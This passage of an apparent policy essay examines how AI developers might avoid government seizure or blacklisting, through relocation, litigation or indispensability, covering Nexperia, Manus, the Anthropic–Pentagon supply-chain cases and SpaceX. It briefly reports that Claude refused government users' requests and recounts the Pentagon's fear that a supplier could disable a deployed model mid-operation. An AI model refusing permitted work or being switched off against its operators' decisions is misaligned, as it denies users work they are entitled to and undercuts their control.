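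Companies therefore looked for foreign partners of the right size. An American company worth $80 billion needed a partner worth more than $20 billion to get below the upper line, and more than about $53 billion to get below the lower one. The medical device maker Medtronic merged with Covidien, an Irish company, in January 2015, and its shareholders received about 70% of the new parent. In November 2015 the drug company Pfizer agreed to a $160 billion merger with Allergan, also based in Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company, and its managers would have stayed in New York.

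On 4 April 2016 the US Treasury began to exclude from its measure of the foreign company any shares that company had issued to buy American companies in the three years before the deal. Allergan had grown largely through such purchases. If those shares made up half of Allergan's value, for example, Pfizer's owners would be counted as holding 56 / (56 + 22), or about 72%, of the combined company instead of 56%.

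Pfizer and Allergan cancelled the merger two days later and gave the Treasury's action as the reason. Their statement is more direct evidence of motive than bunching, where economists infer motive from a spike in the data. In September 2017, more than a year after the companies cancelled the merger, a federal court in Texas struck down the new rule because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The Treasury reissued the rule properly in 2018.

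A developer in the middle of a move would run the same risk. Pfizer needed months to complete its merger, and during that time the Treasury stopped it without a new law or a lawful procedure.

### Nexperia

Pfizer lost a merger when it tried to move abroad. The Dutch government stepped in at Nexperia, a chipmaker that grew out of Philips' semiconductor division, because it feared a move abroad. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia's chips are simple, but carmakers use them in very large numbers. The company makes most of them in Europe and sends about 70% to China for packaging.

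On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 emergency law that let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company. For up to a year, Nexperia could not relocate parts of its operations or dismiss executives without approval, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). On 1 October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded its owner, Wingtech. The court then placed all but one of Wingtech's Nexperia shares under a temporary administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had started the case, and the government denies any part in it.

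The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) accuses Zhang of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Four sources familiar with the government's thinking told Reuters that Zhang planned to lay off 40% of the European staff, according to The Standard's *Dutch government took control of Nexperia over fears it was being gutted*. They said he had already sent chip designs and machine settings from Manchester to a Wingtech plant in China, and that equipment from Hamburg was to follow.

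These sources may have wanted to justify the government's decision, and the government had other reasons to act. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), judges found that Nexperia had ordered about three times as much as it needed from one of Zhang's own companies, which "bordered on recklessness". The United States had also just extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company, and Wingtech was on the blacklist. Van Gerven (2025) notes in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that the ministry acted one day after it became clear that the restrictions would reach Nexperia. Karremans denied that any other country had pressured him.

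The feared transfers were therefore not the only cause, and the order might have come without them. But the order specifically restricted relocation, which is good evidence that the ministry wanted to stop assets from leaving.

China retaliated on 4 October by blocking exports of Nexperia's products, and some European carmakers had to slow or suspend production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Zhang and others had run Nexperia.

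By then the company had split in practice, with each side keeping the plants in its own territory regardless of who owned the shares. The Dutch headquarters cannot use the packaging plants in China, and the Chinese business cannot get wafers from Hamburg or Manchester. The head of the Chinese business expected to have a complete Chinese supply chain for its three main product lines by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

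The two sides are also suing each other. In a Chinese court, Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. The court has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units. Wingtech has also said it could bring a claim under an investment treaty.

Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Wingtech disclosed a proposal from the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia. Under the proposal, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation, which the officials deny. They also deny that they are preparing to divide Nexperia. A week later the court allowed the officials to approach investors and forbade Wingtech to interfere, with fines of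 up to €300 million if it does. Wingtech plans to appeal. Its revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

### Why a planned exit can bring on a takeover

Under the takeover condition *sV* − *C* > *L*, the state seizes a company if it would gain more from the seizure than from leaving the company alone (*L*). If the company is about to leave, *L* may soon disappear. Suppose that $300 billion of a developer's value would survive a seizure (*sV*) and the seizure would cost $200 billion (*C*), for a net gain of $100 billion. Leaving the developer alone is worth $150 billion to the state if the developer stays and nothing if it goes. A government that expects it to stay will not seize it. But if officials put the chance of departure above one in three, leaving it alone is worth less than $100 billion on average, and they do better to seize it first.

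Officials may be able to stop a move without taking ownership, though. The Dutch minister took only a veto over Nexperia's decisions, and US officials could keep an American model in the country by refusing an export licence. A developer that openly prepares to leave is therefore more likely to provoke restrictions on leaving than full nationalisation, at least at first.

### Manus

Manus, an AI company founded in Beijing, became known in early 2025 for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as web research by itself. In July 2025 it announced that it had moved to Singapore, and it cut its workforce in China. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion and that Manus would shut down its remaining operations in China.

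*China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that Manus may have moved to Singapore because of US policy. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury had reportedly looked into an earlier investment in Manus by the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. As a Singaporean company, Manus could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could not.

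Chinese officials opened a review of the sale. In March 2026 they summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the country's economic planning agency blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus employees had already joined Meta, and the investors had reportedly received their money.

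The order was one sentence long and gave no detailed reasons. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* that officials disregarded the Singaporean address because the technology, the founding team and much of the data came from China. Zhou also thinks they saw the move as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. Gordon likewise believes that such an obvious relocation may have made the Chinese government feel it had to act, even if Manus was not very important strategically.

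Meta gave in and by June had cut Manus off from its data systems, while the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced its return to independence in August. By September the founders were running it again, although its future ownership was uncertain (China Money Network, 2026, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*).

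Beijing reversed a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one, and its hold over two people probably helped. But it had not publicly blocked Manus's move to Singapore five months before the sale, and Manus was still based there afterwards. A company that moved and stayed independent might have had less trouble. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start, when the government has little reason to stop them.

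### Barriers for a US developer

Export controls would be the first obstacle for an American developer. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get an export licence, effective immediately. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of its best AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exemptions for companies from 18 allied countries. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but a later government could use the same legal powers to write a new one.

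Export rules generally do not cover published technology. A developer could therefore avoid them by publishing its weights, but it would then have nothing exclusive left to protect, and anyone could get the model, even if it were dangerous.

Copying model weights abroad takes hours, but building a large data centre usually takes a year or more. The US government can also restrict which chips go into it, because US export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. With cooling, 35,000 of these chips use roughly 75 megawatts, while developers are designing the largest American sites for a gigawatt or more. Close allies such as Britain and Japan can buy chips more freely. But if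 an American cloud company runs the foreign site, US investigators can still require it to hand over data stored there.

Employees can resign and emigrate, but some American rules would still apply to them abroad. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Congress or the Commerce Department could try to restrict AI research in a similar way. Founders who gave up their citizenship to avoid such rules could owe tax on the rise in value of shares they had not sold.

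If the developer moved by selling itself to a foreign company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the sale, and the president could block it. Zhou compares this committee's reviews with the Chinese review that stopped Meta, because both look at the substance of a deal more than its legal form. A merger that left Americans with most of the shares, as Pfizer planned, would be less likely to count as a foreign takeover, but it would leave most owners within reach of American courts.

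The new host government might eventually try to control the company or its technology too. The Dutch minister had authority over Wingtech's factories in Europe even though their owner was Chinese. In 2022 the British government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A developer that moved to London to escape US government control could find it harder to take its technology out of Britain than it was to bring it in. A small host country might also give in to American pressure, especially if it depended on the United States for chips or defence.

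### Threats to leave

AI companies have talked about leaving more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, warned against attempting blackmail. Within two days Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final Act still imposed duties on general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them. Negotiators softened some of the rules, but France, Germany and Italy had also pressed for that, partly to help their own developers, so nobody can tell how much Altman's threat contributed.

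Meta went further in 2024 by withholding a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A company can do this without moving anyone, because the EU is only one of its markets. Withholding a model would not protect an American developer from a US takeover, since its staff and weights would still be in the United States.

During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was later vetoed, OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would apply to any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. A developer would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices there to avoid the law.

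Talk of leaving was more productive during OpenAI's reorganisation. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if state officials opposed the plan. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation and listed a commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if California sued. The state valued a promise to stay even without a threat to leave. If OpenAI had moved to Texas, it would still have had to satisfy Delaware, where it was incorporated, and the federal government.

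## Going to court against a takeover or a blacklisting

A developer that stays in the United States can ask a court to stop the government from taking it over or blacklisting it. Its lawyers would probably use one or more of these arguments:

- The government has no legal power to act. The president and federal agencies have only the powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives them.
- The agency gave poor reasons or skipped a fair process. Courts can set aside an "arbitrary" decision, for example if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The Constitution also normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest.
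- The government is punishing the company for its speech. The company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. Officials can then try to show that they would have done the same anyway.

MetLife used the second argument to escape its designation as systemically important. Steel companies used the first to recover their mills from President Truman.

### The steel seizure of 1952

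In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

The companies sued, and a district judge ruled for them within three weeks. An appeals court let the government keep the mills until the US Supreme Court decided the case. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The owners got their mills back, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

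Justice Black wrote for the majority that Truman needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act still allowed some requisitions in 1952, but the government had not followed the Act's procedure, which government lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take private property at home to keep production going.

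Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. He put the steel seizure in the last group.

*Youngstown* is therefore most useful to a developer if a president seizes the company without authorization from Congress. If Congress had passed a takeover law, the developer would have to argue that officials had misapplied it or that it was unconstitutional.

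### The AIG shareholders

The government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008 with an $85 billion loan and took a 79.9% stake in return. AIG's largest shareholder, Starr International, sued for about $40 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. Maurice Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive, ran Starr.

In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had acted illegally in its bailout of AIG. The law let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans and charge interest, but not demand ownership of the borrower. Wheeler awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything.

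In 2017 an appeals court vacated the finding of illegality as well. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had declined to sue in 2013, after the government had sold its last AIG shares. The board of a developer still under state control might be even less likely to sue, so the developer's owners would do better to go to court before the government could replace the directors.

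If the government lawfully takes a developer's property, the Fifth Amendment entitles the developer to just compensation, normally the property's market value. It is much less clear whether the government would owe anything for suspending a dangerous model, because courts often let the government restrict harmful activities without paying.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No AI developer has yet had to fight a takeover in court, but Anthropic has fought a blacklisting. US defence and intelligence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

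Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was not written to account for what AI could do with data on Americans.

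The Pentagon thought a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon never invoked the Act, and no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed this.

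Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

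### Two designations in two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
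| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Government's measures blocked on 26 March | Request to suspend the designation refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | Against Anthropic, 25 September |

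The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Under § 4713, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its contracts and the subcontracts under them, but it cannot stop a contractor from using the supplier for unrelated work.

### The San Francisco judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years without calling Anthropic a security risk, and the possibility of a designation first came up after the dispute had reached the press. Michael complained in his risk memorandum that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

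The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. If that was the real concern, accepting the terms would not have removed it.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. The memorandum warned that the company might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version. The government did not dispute this evidence. Lin concluded that a conversation beforehand could have cleared up the misunderstanding.

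Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. It had not explained to Congress why milder measures would fail, although it could have stopped buying from Anthropic. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

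Anthropic argued under *Youngstown* that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but it cited procurement statutes only in passing. Judge Lin held that this was not enough to show he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She relied on other grounds to block the agencies from carrying out his order.

The Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and the judgment did not force anyone to buy from the company.

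### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

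The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile conduct. The majority read the word more broadly, as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority also read "deny" as declining to allow something. Under these definitions, a supplier can be a risk because of what it does to a product, whatever its motive.

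Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for people who use deception to subvert government systems. She objected that, on the majority's reading, a supplier able and willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product, so the government would hardly need to assess the risk.

Both readings have some support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed actions, which suggests the others do not require malice. But the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples before it. Henderson's reading also gives the law a clearer limit, since nearly every software licence restricts what the customer may do. Kevin Frazier, a legal commentator, makes a similar criticism to Henderson's in *Why Anthropic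 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's words pointed to different threats.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards.

### Why the courts disagreed

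The different statutes explain part of the conflict. "Any person" includes a loyal American supplier much more easily than "an adversary" does, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". The measures also differed, and a ban on all business with military contractors seems more punitive than a decision about what the Pentagon itself will use.

But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin noted that some of the refused requests came from a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that the dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, but that Anthropic did nothing to stop that use and its chief executive later told the Pentagon he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit treated both episodes as evidence that Claude might not perform as needed,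 and it gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the majority's view that the president and the Secretary must balance the competing risks.

The disagreement over speech is harder to settle. The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused the contract terms, and he did not ask it to stop talking to the press. But the refusal alone does not explain why he tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' private business, which the government later conceded no statute authorized. Officials may well have been reacting to both the refusal and the public criticism. The legal question would then be whether they would have gone as far without the criticism, and the answer could differ for each measure.

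On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive, but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

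The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What a lawsuit can achieve

An early injunction can be worth more to a company than a final victory. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, and her final judgment came 181 days after it. A company losing $10 million a day to a blacklisting would have lost $270 million by the time of the injunction. Without the injunction, it would have lost $1.81 billion by the final judgment.

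After the injunction, the administration removed the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The D.C. Circuit, however, left the § 4713 designation in force after weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. A company that needs quick relief is therefore in a weaker position if the government has acted during a war.

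A lawsuit can also force officials to disclose their reasons. Anthropic saw the documents behind the § 3252 designation only after it sued. They showed that the government's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum, which Michael had completed one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a second statement he filed a week later omitted this claim. By the summer, the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

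Anthropic could also use its negotiations with the government as evidence. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She thought the same of the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Officials who threaten a company with both blacklisting and the Act at once may therefore weaken their position in court.

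It is less clear whether suing improved Anthropic's bargaining position. On 17 April, while both cases were pending, its chief executive had constructive talks at the White House about Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. But the government wanted access to Mythos anyway and might have held the same talks without a lawsuit. The Pentagon had also been willing to negotiate before Anthropic sued.

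Finally, a company can win a permanent bar, as Anthropic did in San Francisco, but officials may still be able to act under another law. Anthropic's judgment was on § 3252. The § 4713 designation remained in force, so the military and its contractors still could not use Claude for the Pentagon's work. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes § 4713 as rarely used, and few companies would have planned for it before the dispute.

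Losing a lawsuit can leave a company worse off than not suing. Before September, a supplier could argue that § 4713 applied only to hostile conduct. The D.C. Circuit is the only court that can hear these cases, so its broader reading will apply to every supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. A rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms this year could face the same reading if it objects to new terms later.

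### How Congress could weaken a lawsuit

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose access to the kind of early injunction that helped Anthropic most. Only constitutional claims could go to court before the Secretary of Commerce issued a final order, which could take 45 days. If the developer then got an injunction 17 days after suing, as Anthropic did, it would have waited 62 days. At $10 million a day, the wait would cost $620 million, compared with Anthropic's hypothetical $270 million.

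The exception for constitutional claims would let a developer that had criticised the government argue retaliation at once, but a developer that had kept quiet would have little evidence for that claim. Either could argue that the process was unfair, but this would be harder to win because the bill offers an expedited hearing during the provisional order. Developers would have to wait to argue that the Secretary had misjudged the danger or misread the definition of catastrophic risk.

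Final orders are also hard to challenge because each lasts at most 90 days and the Secretary can keep renewing them. Anthropic's cases took 171 and 200 days from filing to the main ruling, so a developer could still be arguing about the first order when the second or third was in force. Judges can rule on an expired order if the dispute is likely to recur, but the Secretary could rely on newer evidence for each renewal.

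The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would both send legal challenges to Washington, where the D.C. Circuit would hear them directly or on appeal. A company based in San Francisco could no longer bring its main case in its home city, and its lawyers would have to address the deference the D.C. Circuit showed the Pentagon in September.

The FRONTIER Act would strengthen a developer's case in one respect, because officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. A president who seized a developer on that ground without using the procedure would be acting against what Congress had decided, the situation in which Jackson thought a president's power was weakest.

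The Sanders share levy might be the hardest measure to stop in time because it is a tax, and federal law generally prevents courts from blocking the collection of a tax before the taxpayer has paid. The owners might have to hand over half their company and then sue to get it back while the government's representatives sat on the board.

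## Becoming indispensable to government

Officials might never try to take over a developer if they needed something from it that only a willing company could provide. A developer could reach that position by working for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, whether or not it took the work to protect itself from a takeover.

### Indispensable or merely valuable

A company is indispensable to a government if the government could not soon replace what it would lose if the company stopped cooperating. A gold mine can be valuable without making its owner indispensable, because the gold is still there after the owner leaves. Much the same is true of an AI developer's chips and model files. If a developer is indispensable, it is more likely to be for its future work, such as correcting a model's faults or training the next one.

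The time needed to replace a service matters as much as the service's value. Suppose a service is worth 10 units a month to the state. If a replacement takes six months, the state loses 60 units. If a rival can take over after one month, the state loses 10.

### The takeover condition in numbers

In the takeover condition *sV* − *C* > *L*, a company's value (*V*) counts in favour of seizing it, and its cooperation (part of *L*) counts against. The table assumes that a seizure costs the state 10 and that cooperation is all the state gets by leaving the company alone.

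| Situation | Value (*V*) | Share surviving (*s*) | Gain from seizing (*sV* − *C*) | Value of cooperation (*L*) | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 50 | 60 | Leaves the company alone |
| More survives a seizure | 100 | 80% | 70 | 60 | Seizes it |
| The company grows | 150 | 60% | 80 | 60 | Seizes it |
| Cooperation grows too | 150 | 60% | 80 | 90 | Leaves it alone |

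When the company's value rises from 100 to 150, the gain from seizing it rises by 30. To avoid seizure, the company would have to make its cooperation worth more than 80. A developer therefore becomes a more attractive target if it grows by selling to consumers and businesses without becoming more useful to officials.

The table also assumes that the state loses all the company's cooperation when it seizes the company. If the state could then buy services worth 25 from a rival, a seizure at the starting point would lose it only 35 in cooperation and leave it better off overall. But officials would also have less reason to seize the company, since they could switch to the rival instead. A replaceable company may therefore be more likely to lose its contracts than its independence.

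### SpaceX and the 2025 quarrel

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, was very hard to replace when Musk fell out with President Trump in June 2025. It launched most of the Pentagon's military satellites, and its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft in service that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. The Associated Press article *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025) reports that NASA would have had to rely on Russia without Dragon.

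On 5 June Trump threatened to cancel Musk's federal contracts. Musk answered that he would retire Dragon, then took this back a few hours later (Ahmed and Causit, 2025, *Trump-Musk showdown threatens US space plans*). The same day Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, urged him to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, although the Act no longer lets a president requisition property.

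The White House then told the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion. One person familiar with the order called the review "political ammunition", according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies to fill in a scorecard for each contract. Agencies had to list the contract's value and whether any competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

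The scorecards in effect tested whether a company was indispensable, and SpaceX largely passed. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had judged most of its contracts critical to the Pentagon and NASA. A few might face further scrutiny, but the government had cancelled none, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX*.

The SpaceX case is good evidence that officials hesitate to cut off a company they cannot replace, but much weaker evidence that they would hesitate to seize one. Cancelling the contracts would have given the government no rockets, so even modestly useful cooperation was a reason to keep them. A seizure would have given it the rockets, the launch sites and perhaps most of the engineers, so SpaceX's cooperation would have had to be worth more than all of that to deter one. The law may also have helped SpaceX, since Reuters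 found it unclear whether the government could legally cancel the contracts.

Officials also started looking for alternatives to SpaceX. During the quarrel NASA and the Pentagon urged Rocket Lab, Stoke Space and Blue Origin to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, according to a Washington Post report cited by KMJ, a Californian radio station. In October 2025 NASA said it would let other companies compete for SpaceX's contract to land astronauts on the moon, although Bloomberg's *NASA Opening Up SpaceX Moon Landing Contract to Competition* (2025) linked this to delays with SpaceX's Starship rocket. Two months before the quarrel the Space Force had already divided launches worth $13.5 billion among SpaceX, Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance, according to Roulette and Taylor's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*, so the effort to spread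 the work was not purely a reaction to Musk.

An expert quoted by The National (2025) considered SpaceX "secure for now" because there were no near-term alternatives. By May 2026 Musk was travelling to China with Trump in a business delegation, so it is unknown how long SpaceX would have remained secure if their quarrel had continued.

### AI suppliers to the Pentagon

Anthropic also looked hard to replace in early 2026. Its Claude models were the only AI service the Pentagon allowed for classified work, according to heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. The military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters. In February, a senior official conceded that the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement" before it could drop the company,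 according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

The government blacklisted Anthropic less than two weeks later, and the military kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran while it waited for a substitute. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff had to disconnect Claude one system at a time, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network, according to Scientific American. People who had spent months learning where Claude tended to go wrong also had to learn another model's weaknesses.

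Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*), more than a month after its end-of-August target (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*). The change took a little over seven months. Being hard to replace gave Anthropic some time, but the company still lost the contract and its good standing.

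The replacements may not be as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and so had a motive to say this. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. Even so, officials evidently preferred some loss of quality to a supplier that refused their terms.

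SpaceX's competitors needed years to build and test a spacecraft, whereas OpenAI, Google and xAI already had models on sale. After Anthropic's removal, generals also began calling smaller AI companies, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. Michael thinks relying on any single model was a mistake, so a future supplier may not even get seven months.

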